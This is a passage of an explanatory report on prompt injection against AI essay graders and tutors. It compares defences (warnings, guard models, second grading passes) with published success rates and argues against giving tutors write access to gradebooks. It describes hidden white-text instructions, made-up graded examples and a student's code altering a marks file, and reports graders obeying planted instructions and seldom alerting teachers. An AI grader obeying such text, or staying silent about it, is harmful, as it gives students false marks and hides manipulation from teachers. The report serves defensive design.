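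To measure both rates for a tutor, a researcher would need coursework with marks that human examiners had agreed on in advance. Some simulated students would point to credit the tutor had missed, and others would claim credit for things that weren't in the work, using the same tone and a similar length. A third group would ask the tutor to look again without giving a reason, to show how much marks change without an argument.

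A chat-based exam complicates this because students can show new knowledge while they talk. One of Challen and Zilles's simulated students knew the whole topic but gave a shallow first answer and added detail when the interviewer asked for more. It got the top grade, as intended. Challen and Zilles award full credit for what students volunteer after a general prompt and less for what they produce only after a specific question. The same rule wouldn't suit an essay already handed in, because a good explanation in the chat may show that the student understands the subject but not that the essay deserved a higher mark.

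## How well warnings, filters and second checks work

A school can make manipulation harder without replacing its AI grader. It can clean the file before the grader reads it, add a warning to the grading prompt, screen submissions and the grader's replies with another model, or grade the work a second time. Each defence catches only some attempts.

### Cleaning the file

A program can look for hidden instructions by turning each page into an image, running text recognition on it and comparing the result with the text extracted from the file. Words that appear only in the extracted text are probably invisible to a reader. The program can delete them or show them to the teacher. A school could also grade only the text recognised from the images. Invisible Unicode characters are simpler to handle because coursework almost never needs them, so a program can delete them all.

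The main drawback is having to check harmless differences. Text recognition makes mistakes, especially with handwriting, equations and tables. Many ordinary files also contain text that doesn't appear on the page, such as image descriptions for blind readers or a proofreader's comments. None of the grading experiments described so far tested this kind of comparison, so they provide no error rates for it.

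Cleaning does not remove instructions that are already visible, such as comments in program code or openly typed rules like those in the Taiwan course.

David C warns against relying on a filter that searches for suspicious phrases. An attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, so a list of banned phrases will always be incomplete. An attack that uses made-up examples of graded work wouldn't need any banned phrase.

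### A warning in the grading prompt

A warning tells the grader to ignore instructions in the student's work. Li and colleagues tested three warnings, separately and together. The first, just before the student's answer, put markers around the answer and told the grader to treat everything between them as untrusted. The second, just after the answer, listed common tricks to disregard, such as false rubrics and claims of authority. The third, at the end of the prompt, restated which rubric was valid and told the grader to give the lowest score to an answer that was empty or purely manipulative.

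Warnings add only a few sentences to each prompt, and they changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1% on average. This small average change is reassuring for a class as a whole, but it could hide a serious error for one student. If one answer in 200 fell from full marks to zero, the average would change by only 0.5% of the scale.

With a warning, attacks still succeeded more than 30% of the time on most of the models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted most attacks without a warning. The table averages the published success rates for the five graders. The last column is for PIGuard, the best of the separate screening models that Li and colleagues tested.

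| Attack | No defence | Warning | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written instructions | 66% | 46% | 8% |
| Automated search | 37% | 22% | 8% |
| Made-up graded examples | 68% | 65% | 18% |

The warnings barely affected the made-up examples, which contain no command that the grader could ignore. On GPT-5 mini, two of the three attacks did better with a warning. Automated search rose from 28% to 41%, and made-up examples from 65% to 73%. Chance may explain part of this, but a teacher shouldn't assume that adding a warning always helps.

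The position of a warning seems to matter. Li and colleagues measured how much attention Qwen3-4B gave to a hand-written injection. The warning before the student's answer cut that attention by 54.5%, while the two after it cut it by about 28% and 32%. They suggest that the early warning worked better because it led the model to treat the student's words as data from the start. A later warning has to undo an interpretation the model may already have formed.

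This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The three warnings differed in wording as well as position, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Attention in one small model is also weak evidence about scores.

The Taiwan course put its warning after the essay. When students got past it, Chiang and colleagues rewrote their prompts for later assignments, using the attacks they had collected and defences from published research. In feedback on the last of these assignments, students said the improved grader was still ridiculously easy to hack.

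Keeping the warning secret is not a lasting solution either. Anand argues in *Hacking LLMs* that students will complain about the lack of transparency or persuade the model to reveal the prompt.

### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that screens submissions or grading outputs for signs of manipulation. Li and colleagues put one before the grader to check the student's answer and another after it to check the grader's reasoning. If the first guard found a suspicious passage, the system rejected the answer without grading it. The second guard looked for statements in the reasoning that the grader was following a new instruction. Li and colleagues had noticed such statements in many successful attacks. The system released a score only if the answer and the reasoning both passed.

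The usual measure of a guard is recall, the share of manipulated answers it flags. Li and colleagues' two best guards performed about equally well on familiar commands but very differently on everything else.

| Attack | PIGuard's recall | OSS-Guard's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written instructions | 94% | 96% |
| Automated search | 88% | 7% |
| Made-up graded examples | 78% | 3% |

A school that tested OSS-Guard only on plain commands would wrongly think it had excellent protection. PIGuard was much more reliable, but it missed 22% of the made-up examples on average. It did worse than its average on some material, catching only about three quarters of the plain commands in essays and about half of the made-up examples in one set of science answers.

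To compare the guards with the warnings, Li and colleagues gave each flagged answer the score it had received without the attack. This is a generous assumption, because they had a clean copy of every answer and a school wouldn't. A school would have to remove the added text and grade the rest, or ask a teacher to mark the work. Removing the text could leave part of an instruction behind, so that the score was still too high, or delete part of the real answer, so that it was too low. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this step would add cost.

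Even with that assumption, made-up examples got past PIGuard and raised the score 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the grader. Li and colleagues write that the success rate stayed above 15%, though their figure for GPT-5 mini is 14.8%.

One of Li and colleagues' results is hard to reconcile with their method. On Gemini 3 Flash, hand-written commands succeeded 22% of the time with PIGuard in place, even though it missed only about 6% of them. If every flagged answer got its original score back, the success rate couldn't exceed the share PIGuard missed. The restored scores may have come from a separate run and varied by chance, but Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

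A guard needs an extra model run for every submission, and a second one if it also checks the output. It is still the strongest of the automatic defences tested. It offers less protection against a student who argues with an AI tutor, because a persuasive message may contain nothing that looks like an injection.

### Resistance without a warning to the teacher

An AI grader that ignores a hidden instruction rarely alerts the teacher to it. Wanjura and colleagues found that the leading models mostly resisted injections but mentioned them in only 1.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, mentioned them in 0.1% of trials, and GPT-4o mini, which was easy to manipulate, never mentioned them.

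Whether a model mentions an injection seems to depend on circumstances that a teacher can't control. Models mentioned 4.1% of injections in the middle of a paper but only 0.1% of those at the beginning or end. They mentioned the one-sentence demand 2.3% of the time and the long paragraph 0.6% of the time, possibly because the long paragraph told the grader not to mention it.

If 20 students in a class hid instructions in their papers and each attempt had a 1.4% chance of being mentioned to the teacher, the teacher would have about a 25% chance of hearing about at least one. A student whose attempt fails can try something else on the next assignment.

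Newer models may be more likely to warn of an injection, as Claude Opus 5 was in the invisible-character tests, but a school that sends only the score to its gradebook would discard any warning in the reply.

Wanjura and colleagues advise schools to have another model review the grading transcripts when the stakes are high. That model would need the student's submission as well as the grader's comments, since the comments will usually contain no sign of the injection. David C recommends logging the full input and output, partly because attackers often need several tries and the failed ones can expose them. Saved drafts exposed attackers this way in Kratzke's courses.

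### A second grading pass

Anand used a second pass only for programs with perfect or nearly perfect scores. He explains in *Hacking LLMs* that this did not affect ordinary work and saved the cost of grading everything twice. The second pass added a warning to ignore any request for a favourable result. If the score was still perfect, he graded the program again with further warnings, up to four in all. The first warning caught most of the attempts, a few needed three, and none needed the fourth.

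Anand recognises that a student can evade the check by aiming just below the threshold. A student who asks for full marks triggers it, but one who asks for 85% may not, and 85% is still a large gain if the work deserves 50%.

The method can also be unfair to excellent students. A program that deserves full marks is graded again under each stricter prompt and could lose marks, while one with a slightly lower score keeps its score. Anand also found that some wording could make the grader too harsh. Telling it to evaluate harshly, or to give several reasons against each point, reduced one manipulated program's score to zero, which he says it definitely didn't deserve. He recommends marking by hand if stricter prompts don't settle the matter.

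If the school also regraded a random sample, a student who asked the grader for a score below the threshold, such as 85%, could still be checked. The school would need a trustworthy score for comparison, because the same grader may follow the student's instruction on a second run too.

Chiang and colleagues used their second pass on the Taiwan essays to check for manipulation instead of rescoring them. Detecting a manipulative instruction may be easier for a model than grading the essay, because grading also requires the model to keep the instruction from affecting the score.

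The check flagged about 44% of students, and the same share admitted to an attempt in the survey. Equal totals don't show that the check identified the right students, so they don't establish Chiang and colleagues' conclusion that manipulation is easy to detect afterwards. If the flags had been unrelated to the admissions, about 19% of students would still have been in both groups (0.44 × 0.44), and more than half of the flagged students would have reported no attempt. The real overlap was probably much higher, since many attempts were blatant, but Chiang and colleagues don't report it. A school would need that figure before using such a check to accuse anyone.

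Chiang and colleagues estimate that grading one submission cost $0.05 to $0.09. At that price, a second pass over six assignments from all 1,028 students would have cost roughly $300 to $550, or somewhat more because the checker would also have had to process the first evaluation. Keeping the check's prompt secret is a larger difficulty than the cost. They expected that publishing it would help students learn to manipulate both passes. The checker reads the same submission as the grader, so a student can include instructions aimed at either one.

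### What developers and security agencies expect

Security specialists don't expect these defences to ever stop every attack. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone can ever fully prevent prompt injection and advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop it. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, he thinks that system may not be a good use for a language model.

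OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) discusses a browser that can act for its user. It compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI trains one model to invent attacks and then trains its browser agent to resist them. This reduces the risk but does not guarantee that the next attack will fail.

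Results have improved quickly since then. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success on one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% within 15 attempts for the previous version, Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

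Anthropic and OpenAI both used attacks collected by the testing company Gray Swan, but their tests can't have been identical, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The results therefore don't establish that Opus 5 is about four times as safe as Astra.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is more hopeful, reporting that no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. That result is impressive, but the true share of similar scenarios with a weakness could still be as high as about 2%, and new kinds of attack could do better than those tested.

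Some of the protection comes from safeguards around the model. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without the safeguards and 0.5% with them. A school that builds its own grader on the same model may not get those safeguards, so the lower figure may not apply.

None of these tests measured grading. Gray Swan's attacks are designed to make an agent steal data, destroy files or spend money without permission, all of which a developer can train a model to recognise as harmful. Chiang and colleagues point out that a sentence giving a score of 100 is harmful only when the work doesn't deserve it. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous actions may therefore still give an undeserved mark. The newest models are probably harder to manipulate as graders too, but a school would have to test that on its own assignments.

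### False accusations

A guard that rarely makes mistakes can still raise mostly false alarms if few students cheat. Li and colleagues' results for hand-written instructions imply that PIGuard flagged 94% of manipulated answers and about 0.4% of honest ones. Half of the answers in that test were manipulated, far more than most teachers would expect. The table applies these rates to 1,000 submissions.

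| Share of submissions manipulated | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 470 | 2 | Less than 1% |
| 1% | 9 | 4 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 4 | 80% |

If a course's submissions contained manipulation as rarely as the résumés contained instructions to the model, about four out of five flags would be wrong. A flag is therefore a good reason to open the file, but not enough to start a disciplinary case. False flags may also be more common in some subjects. For example, an honest essay about AI security might quote a prompt injection to discuss it.

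When a teacher finds hidden text in a file, the content matters more than the fact that it is hidden. Image descriptions and leftover comments are normal. A sentence in white text asking an AI grader for full marks is strong evidence that somebody wanted to influence a grader, but it doesn't prove who put it there or whether the student knew about it. The student may have started from a template, as some of the job applicants may have done, or from a classmate's file.

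A student who pastes the question at the top of an essay may also copy a teacher's hidden trap, like Gibson's, without seeing it. A guard could then flag an instruction that the teacher wrote. Before accusing anyone, the teacher should compare the hidden text with the assignment, check the document's editing history if there is one, and ask the student to explain.

In *Hacking LLMs*, Anand had likened one program's long, visible note to marketing. The program still scored high after his second pass, and he couldn't tell whether the code was good or the note had influenced the grader. Students often explain the strengths of their work in a cover note or reflective statement, and many teachers ask them to. A rule against manipulation has to distinguish these explanations from attempts to tell the grader what score to give.

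Proof of an attempt to manipulate the grader also doesn't show that the work is bad. Anand removed the planted comments from another program by hand, and it still got the highest score. He thought the code was really good, but he then found a second instruction in the text that the program generated, so he was unsure how much of the score the code had earned. A school can have a teacher mark a clean copy of the work and decide separately whether the student broke a rule.

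## Why write permission to the gradebook makes manipulation worse

Some manipulation attempts get past every defence, so a school also has to decide what an AI tutor can do with a wrong score. If the tutor can write to the gradebook, the score counts unless somebody later notices and changes it, whereas a tutor without that permission can only propose the score to a teacher.

### How an outside tool posts a score

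When an AI tutor and a learning management system come from different companies, they need a shared way to exchange marks. 1EdTech, which sets technical standards for education software, publishes one called *Assignment and Grade Services*. It distinguishes the score, which the AI tutor sends, from the result, which is the mark in the student's gradebook cell. The two can differ because a teacher may overrule the AI tutor or deduct points for lateness. A "line item" is usually a gradebook column, such as one for a single assignment.

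The learning management system can grant a tool a separate permission, called a scope, for each kind of access.

| Scope | What it lets the tool do in its own columns |
|---|---|
| Post scores | Send new scores, but not read existing marks |
| Read results | See current marks, including a teacher's changes, but not alter them |
| Read line items | See which columns exist and how many points each is worth |
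| Manage line items | Create, change and delete columns |

These scopes cover only the tool's own columns, so a tutor that marks weekly homework can't change a midterm that the teacher marks by hand. 1EdTech also gives an example of a narrower grant that only lets a tool post scores to a single column. The tool can still post a score for any student in that column, because each message includes the name of the student who gets the score. If a language model fills in the name, a manipulated tutor could also change a classmate's mark. Ordinary software can prevent this by taking the name from the student's login.

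Instructure, which makes Canvas, gives developers a sample configuration that requests permission to post scores, read results and manage columns. A tutor that only reports homework scores needs just the permission to post them.

Each message also has a status. "FullyGraded" means the score is final, and "PendingManual" means a person still has to act. A gradebook can flag a pending mark so that the teacher opens the work and completes the grading. The standard therefore supports draft marks, but the tool sets the status. 1EdTech defines no scope that limits a tool to draft scores, so any tool that can post scores can mark them final.

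The standard does little to help schools spot a suspicious score. A message doesn't have to name the person who set the score, and 1EdTech mentions machine scoring as one reason to leave the name out. Learning management systems must also support scores above the maximum, so the Taiwan grader's 94 out of 87 would have been valid. A school that wants to reject such scores has to add its own check.

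### Tokens that reach much further

Software can also connect to Canvas with an access token, a string of characters used in place of a login. According to USNH's *Canvas*, a help page from the University System of New Hampshire, a token could let software, including AI agents, read and change any grades its owner can. The token also bypasses the university's multi-factor authentication, the extra login check. If a teacher has three courses, each with 100 students and ten assignments, an agent with that teacher's token can reach 3,000 marks, while a tool limited to one assignment in one course can reach 100.

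Instructure's *Access Tokens API* includes a field for restricting a token's scope, but a token has no scope limits if the field is empty. This option apparently hasn't satisfied the University of Missouri System, whose *UM Information Security justification for disabling Canvas API Tokens* calls for disabling user-generated tokens until Canvas supports "scoped, auditable, short‑lived tokens" with stronger login protection. It cites the growing number of AI services that request these tokens.

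Schools and Instructure tightened the rules on API tokens in 2026. ListEdTech's *InstructureCon 2026* reports that a security incident at Instructure in May exposed API keys, the credentials that programs use to connect. Ohio State stopped users from creating tokens that month, and Instructure then expired all existing personal tokens, according to Ohio State University's *CarmenCanvas* (2026). Ohio State instructors could create tokens again from 13 August, for at most 90 days at a time, but students still can't. BYU-Idaho now issues tokens on request with permissions based on the user's role, and students get read-only access, according to its *Canvas API Token Request Process*.

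An expiry date limits how long a stolen token works, but a 90-day token still lasts most of a semester. Read-only access protects marks better, because the agent can't change them however badly a student misleads it. A teacher's agent that enters marks can't have this protection because it needs write access.

Instructure's *How do I manage API access tokens in my user account?* states that generating a token to put into an application violates Canvas policy. Applications are supposed to use an approved login method instead. Teachers can easily break this rule without knowing it, because some AI tools ask for a token during installation.

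### What current products allow

Instructure doesn't let its own AI agent change grades. The agent can act for a teacher through more than 500 Canvas functions (Instructure, *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas*) and became available to instructors in March 2026 (Instructure, *IgniteAI Agent Release Notes*, 2026). Instructure's *What IgniteAI Agent Can't Do* lists changing grades in the gradebook among the agent's intentional limits, separately from features it doesn't have yet. The document gives the sensitivity of grading as the reason and doesn't mention student manipulation.

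A separate Canvas feature, which Instructure released on 18 April 2026 and left off by default, grades written work against a rubric. It fills in ratings and comments, which the teacher can edit before submitting the assessment. Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader* says that teachers must review and approve everything first. It also says the feature has "limited defenses against attempts to manipulate or bypass grading instructions", so the teacher's review is an essential protection.

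Other companies also keep a person involved. According to Instructure, TimelyGrader, a third-party grading tool, sends only confirmed grades to Canvas. LearnWise's *Learning Management Systems* describes an assistant for teachers that gets confirmation before making any change.

Exec, a tool in which students practise conversations through role play, grades each finished scenario and automatically posts the score to the gradebook, as Exec's *Grade passback* explains. It sends a new score only if that score is higher than the last one sent for the activity. This rewards students who practise and improve, but it also lets students keep a lucky or manipulated score.

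AI agents can get even wider access through connectors, programs that let an assistant such as Claude operate other software. Composio's *Canvas MCP server for AI agents and assistants* advertises 573 Canvas tools, and Glama's *Canvas LMS MCP Server* offers 172 to any AI agent. Both sets include grading. An open-source connector called Canvas MCP can grade many submissions at once using the teacher's token, according to PyPI's *A Model Context Protocol server for Canvas LMS integration* (2026) and TypingMind's *Canvas MCP 服务器*, a copy of its documentation.

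To guard against prompt injection, the Canvas MCP connector labels text from Canvas as data, not instructions, before passing it to the agent. Messages to several people already needed confirmation, and since August 2026 every deletion has also required a preview and a second call to confirm it. The release history in TypingMind's copy lists no such requirement for grading, although an optional set of instructions for bulk grading includes safety checks. An agent might therefore be able to change 30 marks without the confirmation it needs to delete an announcement.

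These examples cover Canvas and tools that connect to it, so they can't show how common automatic grade posting is across schools. But they show that write permission is a design choice. Two tools can read the same student work, and one can leave the final mark to a teacher while the other enters it automatically.

### The altered marks file

Anand's data science course, where students had to convince a language model that their programs were good, also had a case of altered marks. *A Post-mortem Of Hacking Automated Project Evaluation* describes how one student attacked the grading computer, where Anand's evaluation script ran each student's program. Language models helped to assess the work.

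Whenever Anand ran this student's program, it downloaded and ran more code from the internet. That code changed the student's scores to full marks in the files where Anand stored them. It also damaged some of Anand's spreadsheets and opened a connection that let the student run commands on his computer. The student used the connection to look through the stored results, test changes to them and make the code run again each time Anand logged in.

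Another student's program copied the language model access keys of people who ran it. Anand considered this mostly harmless because the keys had a $2 spending limit and worked only with the inexpensive GPT-4o mini.

After Anand discovered the attack on the marks, he spent more than a day rerunning every evaluation in case he had missed other attacks. He thinks such an attack is hard to hide because a student who uses several methods gives the teacher several chances to find one. The student would also want full marks, and Anand would check the marks at the end.

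In this software attack, the student's code changed the marks file directly, so even a grader that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it. The incident therefore provides no evidence of how often a tutor could be persuaded to record a false mark.

The incident shows the danger of letting software that handles student work also change stored marks. The student didn't need to write a good answer or rely on a grading error, because the evaluation script gave the submitted code access to the results. One altered record also cast doubt on all the others, so Anand had to repeat the whole evaluation. Running each program in an isolated environment that couldn't reach the marks would have blocked the change.

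A general-purpose agent that can run code and has a teacher's access token could possibly do this much damage if it followed a malicious instruction in a student's work, but an AI tutor that only posts scores to one column couldn't.

### The argument against write permission

One reason not to give an AI tutor write permission is that it must read what students write. Security designers can sometimes protect an AI agent by letting it process only material from trusted people. A tutor can't work that way, because the students it has to help also gain from higher marks.

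No known defence stops every attempt, as the tests of warnings and guard models showed, though someone could still find one that does.

A tutor usually allows repeated attempts because students learn by revising their work. With enough attempts, even a small chance of manipulating the grade becomes a large one. This argument is weaker for a final exam with a single submission.

When an AI grader can write to the gradebook, its wrong judgement becomes an official mark that nobody has checked. A teacher might review the gradebook later, but the mark counts in the meantime, and the gradebook may show only a number, not how the student obtained it.

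A draft mark keeps most of the benefit of AI grading, because the tutor can still comment on the work immediately and the teacher can start from a proposed score. Instructure's *Speed Meets Substance* promotes this as "draft-first grading" that saves teachers from starting with nothing. Instructure sells the product, so its claim is weak evidence of how much time it saves teachers.

The time saved depends mainly on how long each review takes. Suppose a teacher has 3,000 pieces of work to mark at ten minutes each, or 500 hours. Reviewing each draft for one minute would take 50 hours, which preserves 90% of the time saved by full automation. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 250 hours and preserve only half. The premise is therefore reasonable for short answers that a teacher can check quickly, but less certain for long essays.

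If the premises hold, giving an AI grader write permission saves the teacher a final review, but it also lets a manipulated grade count without that review. This is usually not worth it for marks that affect a student's final grade.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the security principle of giving each program only the access its task requires. A tutor's task is to discuss and assess work, which doesn't require changing official marks. The principle therefore favours letting the tutor draft marks rather than enter them directly, and giving it access limited to one assignment rather than a token for a teacher's whole account.

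Replacing a broad access token with one limited to a single gradebook column protects other assignments and courses, and makes a major attack much harder. It does nothing about ordinary grade inflation, because the mark the student is trying to raise is in the column that the tutor can still change.

An AI tutor with write permission to the gradebook can become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority by a user who has less. It can change marks, which students can't do themselves. If a student persuades it to enter a higher score, the gradebook receives the entry from an approved tool with valid credentials.

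OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent has authority to take, and advises security teams to verify on whose behalf it acts. This is difficult in grading because the tutor is supposed to act for the teacher, yet the student supplies much of the text that determines its decision. The tutor is also supposed to enter a mark for that student, so a permissions check would not reveal that the mark is too high, which could only be found by assessing the work.

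### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a more specific test for AI agents. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working on its own should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

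An agent that needs all three properties should have supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads spam, can access the user's inbox and can send messages. A hidden instruction in a spam email could make it forward private messages to the attacker. Removing any one of the properties prevents the attack.

An AI tutor with write permission combines three risks. It reads student work, has access to the gradebook and can change marks. The school can't withhold students' text without making the tutor useless. It could keep the tutor away from private records, but the gradebook is itself a sensitive system, and permission to change marks gives the tutor both access to it and the ability to alter it. The practical remedy is to require a teacher's approval before a mark changes.

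Meta allows an agent to start a new session without the untrusted text in its input, but this wouldn't solve the grading problem. One session could mark the essay and pass the score to a second, which would enter it in the gradebook without reading the essay. Instructions in the essay couldn't reach the second session, but if they had led the first to inflate the score, the second would still enter it.

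Meta says the rule is meant to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection and doesn't address less serious ones, such as misinformation in a reply. A false mark on a final exam seems serious enough to count, but one extra point on a practice quiz probably isn't. The rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. Meta warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

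### What the risk could mean for one course

Suppose a course has 300 students and ten assignments, or 3,000 submissions. If 5% of these include a manipulation attempt, there are 150 attempts. An attack that works 15% of the time would produce 22.5 false marks on average, and one that works 0.8% of the time would produce 1.2.

The first rate is about the lowest that Li and colleagues found for made-up graded examples with their best guard in place. The second is for a much more resistant grader. The 5% is an assumption because there is no published figure for how often students in ordinary courses try this.

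The 22.5 false marks would be only 0.75% of the total, and 1.2 would be 0.04%. Even at the lower rate, there is about a 70% chance of at least one false mark during the course.

The totals rise quickly if students can retry. The table assumes that each of the 150 attempts becomes a series of independent tries and that the student keeps the result of any try that succeeds.

| Chance of success per try | False marks after one try | After 5 tries | After 20 tries |
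|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 22.5 | 83 | 144 |
| 0.8% | 1.2 | 6 | 22 |

When students get 20 tries, the resistant grader produces about as many false marks as the weaker grader does when they get one. A school that buys a better model but removes its limit on attempts could be no safer.

The same number of false marks can be spread differently among students. If 15 students make the same 150 attempts by trying once on each of ten assignments, about 12 of them would get at least one false mark at a 15% success rate. If 150 students each try once, an average of 22.5 students would benefit, each on only one assignment.

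Draft marks wouldn't reduce the number of wrong scores, but they would let a teacher catch them before they became official. If the teacher caught 80% of the 22.5 wrong scores, 4.5 would still become official, and if the teacher caught none, all 22.5 would.

### Quiz software already writes marks

Schools have long let quiz software record marks without a teacher's approval, and few people object. In a multiple-choice quiz, the software compares each answer with a key. A student can guess or cheat, but can't change the key by writing a persuasive sentence. If the key is wrong, the software makes the same mistake for everyone, and the teacher can correct the key and regrade the whole class.

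The distinction isn't perfect, because students have also fooled graders that don't use a language model, such as Edgenuity's keyword checker and Kratzke's automatic code grader. Any grader that reads open-ended work can reward the wrong thing, so the argument against write permission applies to some of these systems too.

Grading with a language model adds the risk that a student's answer will change the rules used to mark it. The model can also give two students different scores for the same answer, so the teacher may have no single rule to correct. A school can reasonably allow marks from a multiple-choice quiz to be entered automatically while requiring approval for those from an AI-graded essay.

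### Frontier models resist simple injections

The Wharton test showed that some strong models resist plain commands. If few students attempt manipulation, and most of those who do use a plain command, a strong model may produce very few false marks.

A school still has to know that its grader uses such a model, and the model has to resist attacks beyond the simplest ones, such as made-up graded examples and persuasion in conversation. The makers of a grading tool could also change the model, and the school might not repeat its tests.

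Resistance to manipulation weakens the case for reviewing every mark solely to catch it. In the course with 300 students, a teacher would have to review 3,000 drafts to catch about one false mark at the 0.8% rate, which would take 50 hours at a minute per draft. The review makes more sense because it can also catch ordinary grading mistakes.

### Teachers can correct marks

A wrong entry needn't be permanent. 1EdTech gives the learning management system final control over a mark, and a teacher can change it by hand. The system may also keep a history of changes. According to ListEdTech, Instructure has offered gradebook backups for system outages. These might also help a teacher restore marks after an agent changes many of them.

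Correction works only if somebody notices the error. A student whose mark is too low has a reason to complain, but one who cheated to get a higher mark doesn't. The AI grader is also unlikely to report the problem, as the Wharton test showed. Each time the tool sends a new score, the learning management system replaces the tool's earlier comment, so an explanation from a previous attempt may disappear.

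University of Illinois' *Moodle LTI Grading Information* (2024) explains that a manual posting policy in Canvas hides marks from students until someone publishes them. This gives the teacher time to check the marks, but the teacher can publish a whole column at once without looking at each one.

Some consequences are also hard to reverse. A student might use an inflated mark to pass a course, keep a scholarship or enter a more advanced class. If the teacher grades on a curve, the mark may lower other students' grades. Correcting the mark a day later could prevent all of this, but after a year it would probably be too late.

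### Practice scores matter little

Direct write permission can be sensible for practice work. Students benefit from instant scores and repeated attempts, and a false score mainly deprives the student of accurate feedback. If a teacher had to approve every practice score, the tutor could become too slow to be useful.

The harm from a manipulated practice score depends on what the score is used for. If practice work counts for 5% of the final grade, raising the practice score from 60% to 100% adds two percentage points, which is enough to change the grade of a student near a boundary. A practice score could also unlock an exam or count as evidence that a student has completed the course.

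A school can limit the risk by letting the tutor write only to a practice column that doesn't affect the final grade. The school should also use a different grader for important exams, because students could use unlimited practice attempts to find a manipulation that works on the practice grader. With those limits, there is little reason to deny the tutor write permission.

### Weak points in the argument

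The argument rests on laboratory results, reports from courses that allowed manipulation, and general security principles, because there is no well-documented case from an ordinary course. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they aren't enough to estimate how much harm schools have suffered.

The benefit of a draft mark also depends on whether the teacher examines the work, which matters more than having the right to approve the mark. A teacher who releases every draft unread provides no more protection than automatic entry. A teacher who allows automatic entry but carefully checks a sample of marks each week might catch more false ones.

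Ordinary grading errors may be a larger problem than manipulation. Errors like those in the Estonian study, where no student was trying to deceive the grader, could affect far more students than a few successful injections. They are a reason for teachers to review the work of any AI grader, even one that students could not manipulate.

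## Grading designs that keep the tutor out of the gradebook

A school can use an AI tutor without letting it enter official marks. The tutor can give comments only, propose a draft mark, leave the marking to a separate grader, or record marks only in a practice column. These designs differ in what a student can still influence and how much work they leave for the teacher.

To compare these designs, take an essay marked out of 20, with up to four points for each of five criteria. The essay deserves 12, but the student has added a line in white text telling any AI to award full marks, and the AI tutor follows it. If the tutor could write to the gradebook, the official mark would be 20.

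### A tutor that gives no mark

A feedback-only tutor comments on drafts and answers questions but cannot return a score through the software. A hidden line in the essay can make the tutor praise it, but this mostly hurts the student, who gets no useful advice. The teacher later marks the essay from scratch and gives it 12 out of 20. Even if the student persuades the tutor to type "20 out of 20" in the chat, no program collects the number.

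The teacher still does all the marking. To save some of the time spent on comments, *Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) proposes that the AI draft an explanation after the teacher enters a score. The teacher can then use, edit or discard the draft. The hidden line could spoil the explanation, but it can't change the score, which the teacher has already entered. The teacher should avoid reading the tutor's earlier comments before marking, because glowing comments could influence the mark.

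### A draft mark for the teacher to release

In this design, the tutor proposes a score of 20 with its reasons and waits for the teacher to release the mark. The student can influence the proposed score as much as if the tutor could write to the gradebook, so all the protection comes from the teacher. A teacher who reads the essay first should notice that an ordinary essay has a perfect score, but one who releases the mark without reading it gives the student 20.

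If the tutor also chats with the student, the student can argue the draft score up before the teacher sees it. The teacher should see the tutor's first score, its final proposed score, and the conversation. Hiding the draft score from the student until grades are released also helps, because a student who has seen a 20 will experience the teacher's 12 as a loss of eight points and will probably complain.

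### A separate grader that returns only a score

Some designs limit the harm a model can do when it is fooled. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build AI agents so that untrusted text they have read cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. Two of these are especially relevant to grading.

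In a "plan-then-execute" design, the agent fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. For example, an assistant asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss would plan to read the calendar and then send a message to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry could change the text of the message, but not who receives it. A grader would plan to score one essay and save the result to one student's record. Instructions in the essay could still change the score, but not where it is saved.

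In the "map-reduce" design, a model with no access to tools reads each document separately and returns a restricted output, such as a number. A program or a second model then combines the outputs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to software that screens résumés. If one model reads all the résumés together, an applicant can hide an instruction in theirs to reject other candidates. Having a separate model score each résumé keeps that instruction from affecting the other candidates' scores.

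The same approach could work for coursework in four steps:

1. The student discusses the essay with a tutor that has no part in marking it.
2. At the deadline, the software sends the essay to a grader that has no tools and can't see the chat or anyone else's work.
3. The grader returns five whole numbers, one for each criterion.
4. An ordinary program rejects anything except five numbers from 0 to 4, adds them up and takes the student's name from the login.

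The student can't argue with this grader or try again. The hidden line can't change a classmate's score or send a command to the gradebook. It also can't produce a mark above the maximum, which one student in Taiwan managed to get. But it can still produce five scores of 4, which the program would accept as a valid total of 20.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for résumés, where text in a résumé can still raise that résumé's ranking. Employers usually interview candidates before hiring them, which gives them another chance to find the problem. In grading, the student's own inflated score is the main harm, and there may be no later check. The separate grader's score should therefore still be a draft when the mark counts.

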